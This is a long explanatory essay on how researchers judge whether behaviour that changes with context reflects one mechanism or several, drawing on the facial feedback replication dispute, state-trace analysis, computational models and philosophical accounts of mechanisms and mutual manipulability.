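# One mechanism or several: how researchers interpret behaviour that changes with context

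## The question: one mechanism or several

People, animals and artificial neural networks (computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections among many simple units) can behave differently when details of a task change, such as the wording, the lighting or who else is present. Researchers who find such a difference have to decide whether the two situations use different underlying mechanisms or a single mechanism working in two different ways. Measurements of behaviour are often compatible with both. The answer determines what a theory has to explain and which experiments count as repetitions of one another.

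### The facial feedback dispute

The problem arises in a long-running dispute in the psychology of emotion over the facial feedback hypothesis, which holds that people's facial movements influence what they feel, so that smiling makes them somewhat happier. In *Inhibiting and facilitating conditions of the human smile*, Strack, Martin and Stepper (1988) tested this without asking anyone to smile, by having people rate cartoons while holding a pen in the mouth. Gripping the pen with the teeth contracts a muscle used in smiling, while gripping it with the lips contracts another muscle that hinders a smile. The participants believed that the study was about doing tasks with unusual parts of the body, as injured people often must. On a funniness scale from 0 to 9, those with the pen between their teeth gave the cartoons an average of 5.14, and those with the pen between their lips gave 4.32.

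Nobody repeated the experiment directly until Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran it in 17 laboratories under one protocol, with the analysis fixed in advance. Across 1,894 participants the difference was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. No laboratory found a difference as large as the original. The protocol differed from the 1988 one in using new cartoons, giving the instructions by video, asking how amused people felt instead of how funny the cartoon was, and placing a video camera in front of each participant to check that the pen stayed in place.

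Strack pointed to the camera. Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018) then tested whether it mattered in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*. They randomly assigned 200 people to hold a pen in their teeth or lips, with or without a camera present. In the camera groups, the experimenter announced a recording and aimed the camera at the participant's face, although it recorded nothing. The analysis covered 166 people. Without the camera, the teeth group averaged 5.75 and the lips group 4.92, almost exactly the same gap as in the 1988 study. With the camera, the averages were 5.21 and 5.15.

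The evidence for the camera explanation is weaker than it looks. The explanation requires the teeth–lips difference to vary between the two conditions, but an effect can be statistically significant in one condition and not in the other even if it is the same size in both. The preregistered test of whether the difference varied gave p = .051, and that was one-tailed. Noah and colleagues calculated that a proper test would need more than 120 people per group, and they had 40 to 43. In the camera condition, the confidence interval for the teeth–lips difference ran from −0.59 to 0.71, so the data don't rule out a sizeable effect there.

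Marsh et al. (2018) noted that many laboratories in the 2016 project had recruited participants from psychology courses, whose textbooks often describe the effect, and that the effects were smaller in those samples. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (2024), a theoretical article, proposes that an audience strengthens the effect of the face, contrary to the camera explanation.

The largest of the later experiments came from the Many Smiles Collaboration, a group of supporters, critics and undecided researchers that included Strack. Coles, March and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, collected data online from 3,878 people in 19 countries and compared three ways of getting someone to smile. Some participants copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some moved particular facial muscles on instruction, and some held a pen in the mouth. Each also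 adopted a neutral pose, and rated their happiness after both poses on a scale from 1 to 7. The main analysis excluded everyone who showed any awareness of the hypothesis. In it, copying a smile raised happiness by 0.49 points over the neutral pose, and moving the muscles on instruction raised it by 0.40. The pen raised it by only 0.04, with an interval that included zero. Under looser inclusion rules, the pen produced a small but clear effect of 0.14.

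Participants in this study were not filmed, so the camera cannot explain the weak result for the pen. Coles and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 286 effects from 137 studies and found facial feedback with and without overt recording. Both findings count against the camera explanation, though neither refutes it. The 2022 participants sat at home, held each pose for five seconds, rated happiness instead of amusement and did not have to hold the pen in place while rating. An experiment that varied only the camera, with enough people to detect the difference, would be far better evidence than any comparison across studies.

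Even if such an experiment confirmed that the camera made the difference, it would leave open whether being observed weakened one process or brought in another. Noah and colleagues offer two accounts of what the camera might do. People who feel watched may look at themselves from the outside and so become less attuned to the signals from their own facial muscles, which sounds like one process receiving weaker input. Alternatively, people who expect someone to check their performance may judge more slowly and deliberately, and attend to the cartoon instead of how they feel. That sounds more like a second way of judging replacing the first, although deliberation might also just change the weight given to different cues within a single process. The team thought both accounts might be true at once. They could not tell them apart because their measurements were ratings of cartoons, and both accounts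 predict the same ratings.

### Phenomena, mechanisms and modes

The camera is an example of a **context factor**: a feature of the task, the setting or the subject that researchers usually assume does not change which process they are studying. Every experiment has dozens, including the size of the stimuli, the lighting, the way participants respond, the number of people in the room, and participants' physical states and past learning. Two laboratories can differ on nearly all of these and still consider themselves to be studying the same process, such as visual working memory. A feature counts as a context factor because researchers make this assumption, even if the assumption is wrong. The 2016 replicators used the camera for quality control, but two years later researchers tested its effect.

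The **phenomenon** that researchers set out to explain with an experiment is a behaviour together with the conditions that trigger, inhibit or modify it. "People find cartoons funnier while a pen between the teeth works their smiling muscles" is closer to a description of a phenomenon than "people find cartoons funnier", because it includes a condition. If observation really does suppress the effect, a full description would also include observation as an inhibiting condition.

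A **mechanism** consists of parts whose organised activities produce a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of this kind, which philosophers settled on after a decade of competing proposals. Some earlier definitions required a mechanism to work regularly or to serve a function. The minimal one requires neither, so it allows for mechanisms that work only once or serve no end. It still requires that a mechanism be *for* some phenomenon, and it excludes anything that makes no difference to that phenomenon. It also requires organisation. Because of how they are arranged in space and time, the parts of a mechanism together do what none of them does alone. A heap of sand lacks this kind of organisation with respect to its weight, which is just the sum of the weights of its grains. The components, activities and organisational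 properties of a mechanism are abbreviated as **CAOs**.

A hair dryer has all of these. Its components include a motor with a fan, a coil of wire and a switch. The fan pushes air, the coil heats it, and they are organised so that the coil sits in the path of the air. The phenomenon is a stream of warm air that starts when someone presses the switch. If the speed control affects only the motor, the higher speed moves more air over the same coil in the same time, so the air comes out cooler. The same parts do the same things, but the fan turns faster. The two speeds are two **modes**, or ways in which one mechanism can operate. A button that cuts the current to the coil also cools the air, but it does so by taking a component out of action. Someone who could measure only the temperature of the air would see it fall in both cases and could not tell which had happened. The psychologist with a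 set of cartoon ratings has much the same problem.

The motor that turns the fan has parts of its own, windings and magnets, which explain how it turns. Philosophers of this school use "level" for the relation between a whole and its parts, so the dryer is at a higher level than its motor, and the motor is at a higher level than its windings. In the brain, an area of cortex is at a higher level than the columns of cells that compose it, and each column is at a higher level than its populations of neurons. Levels in this sense are local, meaning that they relate a whole only to its own parts, so it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is at a lower level than a hair dryer. In most experiments on context, the higher level is the behaviour of the whole person or animal, and the lower level is what happens in the nervous system.

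An explanation can be causal or constitutive. A causal (or "etiological") explanation says what brought a phenomenon about. For example, the air is warm because someone pressed the switch. A constitutive explanation describes the parts and activities that make up the phenomenon while it happens. In the same example, the air is warm because a fan is driving it over a hot coil. The facial feedback experiments all look for causal explanations. By randomly assigning people to sit with or without a camera, Noah and colleagues could test whether the camera changes the ratings. But the camera is an external cause, so even a decisive result would have left open what happens inside a participant rating a cartoon, including the constitutive question of whether there is one mechanism or several.

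### Two errors and three questions

A researcher who sees behaviour change with context can make a **lumping error**, treating several phenomena as one, or a **splitting error**, treating one phenomenon as several. The philosopher Carl Craver has described both errors in these terms.

Lumping different phenomena together makes a researcher's conclusions less accurate. The three smiling tasks of the Many Smiles Collaboration had an overall effect of 0.31 points, which is several times the pen task's effect and smaller than the effect of either other task. This average is a crude summary if all three tasks produce the same phenomenon at different strengths. If the pen task produces something else, the average doesn't describe any real phenomenon, and there is no single mechanism behind it to find. Researchers who lump also miss other differences between the phenomena, such as how quickly each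 one fades with repetition, how it improves with learning or what interferes with it.

Splitting one mechanism into two wastes effort, because two groups of researchers build separate theories of the same thing and don't learn from each other's results. It can also protect a theory from contrary evidence. Someone who declares that observed and unobserved facial feedback are separate phenomena can dismiss 17 failed replications as studies of the wrong one. To prevent this, Wagenmakers and colleagues asked in their report that anyone who proposes a factor such as being observed first show by experiment that it changes the effect. This is a fair demand, but a factor can change the effect by strengthening or weakening a single process, so meeting the demand doesn't show that there are two mechanisms.

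Behind both errors lie three questions that are easy to run together.

- **Does the behaviour differ between the contexts?** Measurement and statistics answer this one. For the camera the answer is still uncertain.
- **Does the phenomenon differ in kind?** A phenomenon can vary in strength, speed or form and remain the same phenomenon, as the stream of air does when the dryer runs faster.
- **Does the mechanism differ in kind?** This depends on the parts and what they do, and also on how much a mechanism can change before it counts as another one.

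A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The dryer behaves differently at its two speeds, though neither the phenomenon nor the mechanism has changed in kind. If a repairer replaces the coil with a ceramic heating plate, a component has changed but the behaviour may be exactly the same. The button that cuts off the coil is harder to classify. On one proposal, the "mechanistic phenomenon" or MP criterion, a context-dependent change in behaviour is a change of phenomenon when the CAOs at work differ, so the cool stream would be a separate phenomenon. Yet most people would say that it is still the same dryer, and the literature calls a mechanism that produces different phenomena in different contexts a multifunctional mechanism.

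Scientists easily move from the first question to the third. Coles and colleagues found that the pen task had a smaller effect than the other two tasks, and they remark that different mechanisms may underlie them. Perhaps people who copy a smile infer from it that they must be happy, while people with a pen in the mouth do not think of themselves as smiling and so do not make that inference. Participants did report that the pen pose felt less like a genuine smile. The team's other explanation is that the pen also works the muscles for biting and so produces a poorer smile, which would be the same mechanism with a weaker input. The size of the effect is compatible with both explanations, and the team treats both as open.

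The word "mechanism" makes the slide easier, because scientists use it in several senses. In the seventeenth century it was associated with the doctrine that all change consists of matter moving and colliding. Climate scientists can call the greenhouse effect a mechanism and mean a system whose parts include the sun, the earth and the atmosphere. When Noah and colleagues write that they cannot tell which of two "mechanisms" the camera triggered, they mean two psychological processes, feeling observed and feeling accountable, and they make no claim about which parts of the brain carry them out. Two such processes might depend on the same neural parts doing the same things, or on different ones. A psychologist and a neuroscientist could therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether the camera introduced a new mechanism, because one counts processes and the other counts organised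 parts.

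## What behaviour alone can show

Researchers who suspect that a context factor matters usually start by changing it and measuring how people respond, as Noah and colleagues did with their camera. Both the change and the measurement are at the level of behaviour. Such experiments can rule out some explanations of why behaviour depends on context if they include several tasks and conditions, though fewer than many researchers have hoped.

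### The cost of switching between senses

In *Verifying Different Modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs*, Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003) had students read statements such as "BLENDER can be LOUD" and press a key to say whether each was usually true. Every important property belonged mainly to one modality (vision, hearing, taste, smell, touch or action). Just before judging that a blender can be loud, some students judged another sound (leaves can be rustling) and others judged a taste (cranberries can be tart). The students saw only words, and nobody asked them to imagine anything. Only about one in twelve transitions between the 300 trials stayed within a modality, so the purpose was hard to guess.

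The first experiment had 64 participants. Half saw the concept and the property together, and a change of modality slowed them by 29 milliseconds, from 1,124 to 1,153. The other half saw the concept 260 milliseconds before the property, and the change slowed them by 20 milliseconds. The two slowdowns did not differ reliably.

The team had predicted a delay because people are slower to locate a tone after a flash of light than after another tone. If knowing that a blender is loud involves partly re-running the experience of hearing one, then thinking about a sound should also take longer after thinking about a taste. A rival explanation is that people keep all their knowledge in one abstract store, where properties of the same modality are linked and so speed each other up. To test this, a second experiment with 88 students included very strongly linked pairs of properties, such as "spotless"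 and "clean". The links sped people up by 1 millisecond, while a change of modality slowed them by 41 milliseconds. The difference between these two effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). But priming between linked words usually fades when unrelated words come between them, as they did here, which is another reason to doubt that links explain the delay.

This rules out one single-store explanation, but not every single-process explanation. Pecher and colleagues suggest that attention stays on the modality of the last property and has to shift when the next property belongs to a different one. That shift might be between separate systems, such as one for sounds and another for tastes, or between kinds of information within a single system that verifies every property. Someone reading prices from a catalogue slows down when asked for a weight because they have to find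 another column, but they are still reading the same catalogue in the same way. Both accounts predict slower responses after a switch, but neither predicts how much slower. To argue for separate systems, the team also cites brain imaging, which is not behavioural evidence.

### Single and double dissociations

Comparing two tasks looks more promising. In a **single dissociation**, a factor affects one task but not another. Zeithamova and Maddox reported one in 2006 from experiments in which people learned to sort items into categories, only some of which followed a rule that people could put into words. Having to hold something else in mind impaired learning of the rule-based categories but had little effect on learning of the others. Zeithamova and Maddox took this as evidence for two learning systems, only one of which relies on working memory.

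A single quantity could produce the same pattern. Suppose both scores depend on how much a person has learned, and the extra load reduces learning. If the score on one task rises steeply with learning and the score on the other barely rises, the load will visibly lower the first but lower the second too little to detect. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool for assessing the number of cognitive systems*, point out that an absent effect lies on the boundary between a slight fall and a slight rise. A single quantity that helps both tasks could explain a slight fall in the second score but not a slight rise, and an experiment that finds no change cannot show which occurred.

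A **double dissociation** adds a second factor, so that one factor harms only task A and the other harms only task B. Even this can be misleading if the two halves come from different studies. Suppose that A is easy, B is hard, and both depend on one ability. People with low ability score 0.60 on A and 0.50 on B, which is the score expected from guessing. People with middling ability score 0.95 on A, but still 0.50 on B. People with high ability score 0.80 on B, but still 0.95 on A because they can do no better on it. A study that lowers people's ability from middling to low will find harm only to A, and another that lowers it from high to middling will find harm only to B.

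A double dissociation with a common baseline is harder to explain with a single ability. Suppose people normally score 0.80 on both task A and task B, but one factor lowers only their A score to 0.60 and another lowers only their B score to 0.60. If more of the ability always improves performance on both tasks, the first factor must have left people with less of it than the second did, because they score lower on A, but also with more of it, because they score higher on B. This contradiction is good evidence that at least two quantities vary. Those quantities could still belong to one mechanism, since a mechanism with several parts can fail in several ways.

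### State-trace analysis

The argument about the common baseline is a special case of **state-trace analysis**, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979. Dunn and Kirsner showed in 1988 that many dissociations are compatible with a single underlying quantity. Newell and Dunn argued in 2008 that state-trace analysis should replace reasoning from dissociations.

The method begins with a **latent variable**, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects what people do, such as the strength of a memory. Suppose that the scores on two tasks, x and y, both depend on a single latent variable t:

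x = f(t) and y = g(t)

Assume that f and g are both increasing, so that more of t means a higher score on each task. If x is higher in one condition than in another, t must be higher there too, because f is increasing. Then y must also be higher, because g is increasing. So if a researcher plots y against x, with one point for each condition, all the points must lie on a single rising curve, whatever the exact shapes of f and g.

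Three conditions with (x, y) scores of (0.55, 0.60), (0.65, 0.72) and (0.75, 0.80) pass the test, since y rises whenever x does. A fourth condition at (0.70, 0.65) breaks the pattern. From the second condition to the fourth, x rises from 0.65 to 0.70, which requires a higher t, but y falls from 0.72 to 0.65, which requires a lower t. If the assumptions hold, the scores depend on at least two latent variables.

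Real scores are averages over a limited number of trials. If each of these came from 100 independent trials, the standard error of the difference between 0.65 and 0.70 would be about 0.07, which is larger than the difference. Researchers therefore test whether the points depart from the best-fitting rising curve by more than chance would explain.

More commonly, researchers test whether a factor changes one score more than it changes another, and treat such an "interaction" as a sign of separate processes. This inference assumes that equal changes in the latent variable produce equal changes in the score. In the example, x goes up by 0.10 at each of the first two steps, while y goes up by 0.12 and then by 0.08, yet one latent variable can account for all three points.

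A single rising curve does not prove that only one variable exists. Dunn and colleagues describe three ways in which a system with several variables can produce such a curve. One is that the experiment may have changed only one of the variables. Another is that the two scores may combine the variables in the same way. For example, when people report whether a faint signal appeared, their performance depends on both how well they can detect it and how willing they are to say "yes". If equal numbers of trials have and lack a signal, plotting the proportion of correct answers against the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms always gives a single line, because each score is a simple rescaling of the other.

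Third, the experiment may change several variables at once. *Visibility predicts priming within but not between people* (Boy and Sumner, 2013) appears to describe such a case. The researchers briefly flashed an arrow, covered it with a pattern of lines and then showed a second arrow, to which people responded with the left or right hand. When the first arrow was hard to see, people responded faster if the second pointed the other way. As the first arrow became easier to see, this reversed, and people responded faster if both pointed the same way. The same shift appeared in seven sets of data. People who were better at making out the first arrow did not show more of this later effect, although the differences between conditions alone might suggest that visibility and its effect on responses reflect one variable. Boy and Sumner concluded that two independent processes share part of the signal,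 so a stronger first arrow increases the input to both.

Newell, Dunn and Kalish applied state-trace analysis to the working-memory result in 2010. Dunn and colleagues report that the points were compatible with a single rising curve once the team excluded participants who had failed to learn. With these participants included, the plot looked more two-dimensional, which the team attributed to the uneven number of failures on the two kinds of category. The result therefore depends on whether to include the participants who failed to learn. People who only guess may tell us nothing about learning, but on a two-system theory, one of their systems might have failed.

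In 2012 the same researchers did find a two-dimensional plot when they varied the number of practice trials and the delay before feedback. It appeared when people were told only whether they had been right and the stimulus was followed by a pattern easily confused with it. They did not find it with fuller feedback or a less confusable pattern, although they acknowledge that the test may have missed it. They had not expected this combination and thought it challenged every model of category learning at the time, including those with one system.

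### Why variables are not mechanisms

A hair dryer shows why counting latent variables is not the same as counting mechanisms. With the coil on, turning up the fan moves more air and makes it cooler, so a plot of temperature against airflow follows a single falling curve. Measurements taken with the coil off don't fit that curve. Two variables now vary, fan speed and coil current, even though all the measurements come from one dryer.

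The switching experiment makes the same point about people. If the switching cost holds for sounds and tastes alike, people verify sounds faster and tastes more slowly after a question about a sound, and the reverse after a question about a taste. One variable, where attention rests, could explain this if it shortens one time as it lengthens the other. But participants who saw the concept early were about 270 milliseconds faster overall. A variable that always moves the two times in opposite directions cannot also shorten both, so a plot of one time against the other would need a second variable. That variable is a head start, which nobody would call another mechanism for verifying properties.

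*Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* reports two-dimensional plots for questions about what people in social exchanges think, do and feel. A single curve did not fit any of the three pairings of questions (p < .001 for each). The departures from a single curve tended to be largest on questions whose correct answer was "no". One of the variables involved could be how readily participants answered "yes", which would not be a separate way of understanding other minds.

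The psychologist Gregory Ashby made this problem central to his criticism of how researchers were using state-trace analysis. In *Is State-Trace Analysis an Appropriate Tool for Assessing the Number of Cognitive Systems?* (2014), he objected that the method was meant to identify data compatible with variation in a single parameter, but researchers were using it to argue against multiple cognitive systems. According to Dunn and colleagues, he produced one-dimensional plots from two models of category learning, one with a single system and one with two. He also argued that many studies had too little data to detect a second dimension, and that the assumption of increasing functions often fails. For example, the proportion of correct answers may be highest when people are moderately willing to say "yes", and lower when they are either more or less willing.

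In *State trace analysis*, Ashby and Bamber (2022) used a single model of how people categorise to show that one system can produce every type of plot. Varying how well the simulated person could tell items apart gave a rising curve, and varying how much attention went to each feature gave a curve that changed direction. Two groups with different attention settings gave two separate curves, and varying both settings freely gave a scatter of points. *State-trace analysis* (2014), which reports simulations with simple learning networks, likewise argues that separate curves can come from a single parameter in theories that most researchers count as single-system.

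Dunn and colleagues accept that the method does not count systems, but add that no statistical method could, because researchers have no agreed definition of a system. Some distinguish systems by function and others by anatomy. They concede much less about the assumption of increasing functions. If a score could go either up or down as the thing it measures increases, they argue, researchers could learn nothing from a change in it. Researchers should replace a measure that has a peak. For example, the rates of correct detections and of false alarms both rise as people become more willing to say "yes", so they measure that willingness better than the proportion correct does. The two-dimensional result of 2012 bears on the concern about too little data, because it shows that the method can detect a second dimension.

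Ashby and Bamber reply that the method doesn't need increasing functions, since a single variable can trace a curve that bends back. This is true, but the assumption matters in experiments with few conditions. A curve that rises, dips and rises again passes through all four points of the worked example, so the fourth point rules out a single latent variable only if both functions are increasing. Without that assumption, a researcher needs many more conditions or some other restriction on the shape of the curve.

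The two sides largely agree about systems. Ashby (2019) cites both his own paper and the reply to it for the view that no state-trace plot can give any information about how many systems there are. Ashby and Bamber still consider state-trace analysis the best available way to find out how many parameters vary. It can refute a theory in which only one parameter varies, which is valuable even if the replacement theory also has a single mechanism.

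### Where a model holds the context

Computer models can test whether one process would be enough to produce a contextual difference. In *The world seems different in a social context*, Tsfasman, Philippsen and colleagues (2022) modelled an experiment by Mazzola and colleagues in which 25 people saw two points and then reproduced the distance between them on a touchscreen. People tend to pull such estimates towards the average of the lengths they have seen, making short ones too long and long ones too short. Participants did this most when they worked alone, less when a humanoid robot indicated the points but ignored the participants, and least when the robot greeted them, made eye contact and encouraged them.

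The team trained ten small neural networks on these data. Each network learned to form an expectation of the length and combined it with the incoming signal, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. If p is the expected value, s is the sensed value, and v<sub>p</sub> and v<sub>s</sub> are their variances (how uncertain each one is), the combined estimate is:

(p / Hv<sub>p</sub> + s / v<sub>s</sub>) ÷ (1 / Hv<sub>p</sub> + 1 / v<sub>s</sub>)

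H is a setting that the researchers left at 1 during training and could change afterwards. Lowering it makes the network treat its expectation as more precise and so rely on it more. For example, suppose the network expects 0.5 with a variance of 0.01 and senses 1 with a variance of 0.001. Lowering H from 1 to 0.1 moves the estimate from about 0.95 to 0.75.

The researchers started each network in the states it had learned for the sociable robot and changed only H. Setting H to 0.4 reproduced the average difference between the sociable and the mechanical robot, and setting it to 0.1 reproduced the average difference between the sociable robot and working alone. Individual people varied more than the model did, but one process with one adjustable setting was enough to reproduce the average effect of company.

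Making the sensed signal less precise worked just as well. In the example, multiplying the signal's variance by 10 also gives an estimate of 0.75, because only the ratio of the two precisions affects the result. So even someone certain that people used this one process could not tell from these estimates whether people working alone trusted their expectations more or their eyes less.

The team also found that activity inside the networks differed between working alone and working with the sociable robot, both at the start and at the end of each response. They took this to suggest that several mechanisms might be involved after all. This is weak evidence about people, because the networks learned only from people's responses and began each condition from a separate state. Their activity shows how one kind of network can reproduce those responses, but a brain may do it differently.

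In the preprint *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models*, Kim (2026) treats the difficulty more generally by asking where a model holds its information about context. In a memory test, for example, people might judge whether they have seen each word before, with payoffs that sometimes favour answering "old" and sometimes favour caution. The same feeling of familiarity can then lead to different answers. A model could represent the payoffs as part of a richer internal state. It could let the response rule depend directly on the payoffs, which amounts to one function with context as an input. Or it could keep the state and the rule the same and add a separate variable, such as how familiar a word must feel before the person answers "old".

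For the model with a separate variable, Kim derives a minimum amount of information that the variable must carry. Let C be the context, S the internal state, O the response and M the added variable, and suppose that context affects the response only through S and M. Then:

I(C; O | S) ≤ I(C; M | S) ≤ H(M | S)

The first term is how much information the response gives about the context once the state is known. The second is how much M gives. The third is the total uncertainty about M given the state, which H denotes here, rather than the setting in the network. Suppose people at one level of familiarity answer "old" 80% of the time under one payoff and 20% under the other, and the two payoffs are equally common. Without knowing the payoff, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, as with a fair coin. Knowing the payoff reduces this to about 0.722 bits. The response therefore carries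 about 0.278 bits about the context, and M must carry at least that much. A variable that records which payoff applies carries 1 bit, more than the minimum.

The inequality follows from standard results in information theory, and Kim chose the percentages for illustration. How far it explains behaviour depends on what the researcher includes in S, because that choice affects the first term. If S contains everything about the payoffs that affects the answer, the first term is zero, even though people behave the same way. The same answers fit all three arrangements and mixtures of them. Kim concludes that choosing between them requires further assumptions, further manipulations or measurements of the process itself.

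## Top-down experiments: changing the task and recording the parts

Researchers usually measure the process itself by recording from the nervous system while people or animals behave. A **top-down experiment** changes the task or the behaviour and records what happens in the parts, while a **bottom-up experiment** disables or stimulates a part and records the effect on behaviour. Researchers who compare contexts often work from the top down, for example by scanning people's brains in both contexts. These recordings are easy to over-interpret without bottom-up evidence.

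### Four kinds of experiment

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver described four kinds of experiment that link levels. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when someone taps it on the head, can illustrate all four. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) use this response as their main example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Biologists know all the worm's neurons and how they connect to one another and to the muscles. Touch receptors turn the tap into an electrical signal in sensory neurons, including ALML, and the signal travels through other neurons to the muscles that move the worm backwards.

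An **interference experiment** disables a part, sets up the conditions in which the behaviour normally occurs, and measures the behaviour. A researcher might destroy ALML and tap the worm's head. If the worm no longer backs up, ALML seems to belong to the mechanism. But a behaviour also depends on things that merely keep the animal alive. People whose hearts had stopped could not complete words in a memory test, yet Craver's 2007 account treats the heartbeat as a background condition of that task rather than part of the mechanism, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) note in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. A behaviour can also continue after a part that contributed to it is disabled. Someone who loses one kidney can still regulate the concentration of their blood plasma, because the other kidney compensates.

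A **stimulation experiment** excites a part and measures the behaviour. If applying an electric current to the neuron ALML makes an untouched worm back up, activity in ALML can cause that behaviour. This doesn't show that ALML makes the worm back up when someone taps it, because the current may push the neuron far beyond its normal range. Craver and colleagues point out that overstimulating ALML can kill the neuron, whereas brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot.

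In an **activation experiment**, the researcher starts the behaviour and records from a part. For example, the researcher taps the worm's head and measures the activity of ALML as the worm backs up. In brain imaging, people likewise do a task while a scanner measures blood flow in different regions. A part can change during the task without helping to carry it out.

A **deprivation experiment** prevents the behaviour, or withholds what triggers it, and records from a part. For example, the researcher leaves the worm untouched and measures ALML. In 2007 Craver set these experiments aside as very rare in neuroscience, but in 2021 he and his colleagues described them as the control condition for an activation experiment. If a neuron falls silent, it may belong to some other process that stopped at the same time. A part may also be essential even though it doesn't change, like the bottom bracket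 of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals in place whether or not anyone is pedalling. A change of context that suppresses the behaviour can also serve as a deprivation experiment, which matters for the MP criterion.

### Mutual manipulability

Neuroscientists combine these experiments because each can mislead, and Craver turned the combination into a rule. On his **mutual manipulability** account, a part belongs to the mechanism for a phenomenon if it lies within the system, some change to its activity changes the phenomenon, and some change to the phenomenon changes its activity. Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and its contributing parts **constitutive relevance**.

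Craver added that a part is irrelevant if neither kind of change is possible. If only one is possible, the rule does not settle whether the part is relevant. But Baumgartner and Casini show that he sometimes applied the rule more strictly. For example, blood flow increases when people perform cognitive tasks. Craver excluded this change from the mechanism because preventing it would not prevent people from doing the task, although the rule as he stated it leaves such a case undecided.

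A recording alone is weak evidence that a neuron is part of the mechanism. A tap might excite a neuron that then makes the worm back up, or it might excite the neuron and separately trigger the movement through other cells. In both cases, the neuron fires whenever a tapped worm backs up, so researchers cannot tell from an activation experiment whether the neuron helps cause the movement or only correlates with it.

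The same problem affects comparisons between contexts. Suppose Noah and colleagues had scanned their participants and found that a brain region was more active when the camera was present. The region might respond to being watched without influencing how funny a cartoon seems, yet its activity and the ratings would both differ between the two groups.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

The requirement that changing the phenomenon should change the part led to a long dispute. Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first. The intervention must be "surgical", meaning it affects the second only through the first. For example, a researcher who uses a sedative to test whether calmness lowers blood pressure needs one that does not also widen the blood vessels.

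Any intervention that changes a whole also changes at least one of its parts. Making a hair dryer blow air, for example, means making its fan turn, because the fan's turning is part of the blowing. Philosophers call an intervention **fat-handed** if it changes other relevant things along with its target. This is usually a practical defect that a better drug or a finer electrode could correct, but it is unavoidable when the target is a whole and the other things are its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter argued in 2016 that mutual manipulability therefore requires an impossible kind of intervention.

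Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argued against the view that wholes cause changes in their own parts. Most theories of causation require a cause and its effect to be distinct, but a whole contains its parts. Causes also normally come before their effects and don't depend on them, whereas a whole and its parts change together and depend on each other. They admit that none of these arguments is decisive.

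They propose instead that apparent top-down causes are "mechanistically mediated effects", which combine two relations. For example, an instruction causes a person to start a task, which is ordinary causation at the level of the person. Doing the task consists partly of activity in certain neurons, which is a relation between a whole and its parts. Saying that the task activated the neurons combines both relations in a single causal claim. On this account, scientists can keep making such claims without supposing that a whole acts on its own parts.

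According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Romero argued in 2015 that interventions on a whole are always fat-handed with respect to its parts, meaning that they change the whole and at least one part at once. On this view, the intervention is a common cause of both changes, so the whole and the part vary together although neither causes the other.

Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel turned this into a test in 2020, which Kistler (2025) describes and criticises in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*. In the test, a part's activity belongs to a mechanism if it lies within the phenomenon in space and time and a suitable intervention changes both the activity and the phenomenon. The two changes must be simultaneous, and the intervention may directly change at most one activity at each lower level. Without the last restriction, an intervention that changed ten parts at once could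 count as evidence that all ten belong to the mechanism.

Kistler, in the journal *Análisis Filosófico*, objects that real organisms don't allow such interventions. A tap directly affects only the first neurons in the chain, and several of those respond in parallel. This objection seems limited, because the definition appears to allow stimulating a single neuron further along. But Kistler also points out that each neuron contains many ion channels (proteins that let charged particles through its membrane), which change shape in parallel, so even stimulating one neuron with an electrode would break the restriction at the level of the channels. Changing the task breaks it much more thoroughly, because it probably alters activity in many parts of the brain at once.

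The 2021 revision by Craver and colleagues removes the need to intervene on the phenomenon as a whole. It develops the idea of "causal inbetweenness" from Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014). A phenomenon runs from an input, such as the tap, to an output, such as the backward movement, and its components lie causally between the two. On this view, an activation experiment changes the input and measures both the component and the output. Neither the tap nor the neuron is part of the other, so the tap can cause a change in the neuron in the ordinary way.

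On this revised account, researchers have enough evidence that a part is a component if interference, stimulation and activation experiments all succeed and the part's activity matches across them. The activity must be of the same kind in each experiment, with values in overlapping ranges. Suppose a neuron fires in rhythmic bursts when someone touches the worm, but an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. A researcher might describe the neuron as "activated" in both cases, but the two activities don't match.

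Kistler largely accepts this description of the experiments but rejects the theory of mechanisms behind it. He argues that if being a component only means being a link between input and output, each link is a chain of smaller links. Repeating the analysis then leaves a single chain of the most basic activities, in which neurons and whole worms are just labels for groups of links. That conclusion seems too strong, because a motor doesn't become a mere label when someone describes what its windings do. In Kistler's version of the top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm, then records from the neuron, then observes the movement. The researcher infers that the neuron is a component only after combining this with bottom-up results, and bases the inference partly on where the neuron is and when it acts.

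### Comparing one context with another

Researchers who only want to compare contexts can ignore most of this dispute. They can test whether context changes the activity of a part by randomly assigning people to contexts and recording from their brains, which is an ordinary causal question. Kistler notes that the controversy is about how to interpret such experiments, not whether they are relevant. However, the recordings don't establish that the part contributes to the behaviour in either context.

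A context factor changes how a mechanism's output depends on its input, so it should be distinguished from the input itself. Baumgartner and Casini observe that tapping a worm changes the input to its mechanism but not the relation between taps and movements. Changing that relation might require rewiring the worm's brain. In the cartoon experiment, the position of the pen is the input and the rating is the output. If the camera matters in the way Strack suggested, it changes how strongly the pen's position affects the ratings.

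The researcher would therefore need to scan people in all four combinations of pen position and camera, not just with and without the camera. A region that is more active with the camera, however people hold the pen, may only be responding to being watched. If a region responds differently to the two pen positions only when the camera is absent, it is a better candidate for what the camera changes, although it could still be a correlate.

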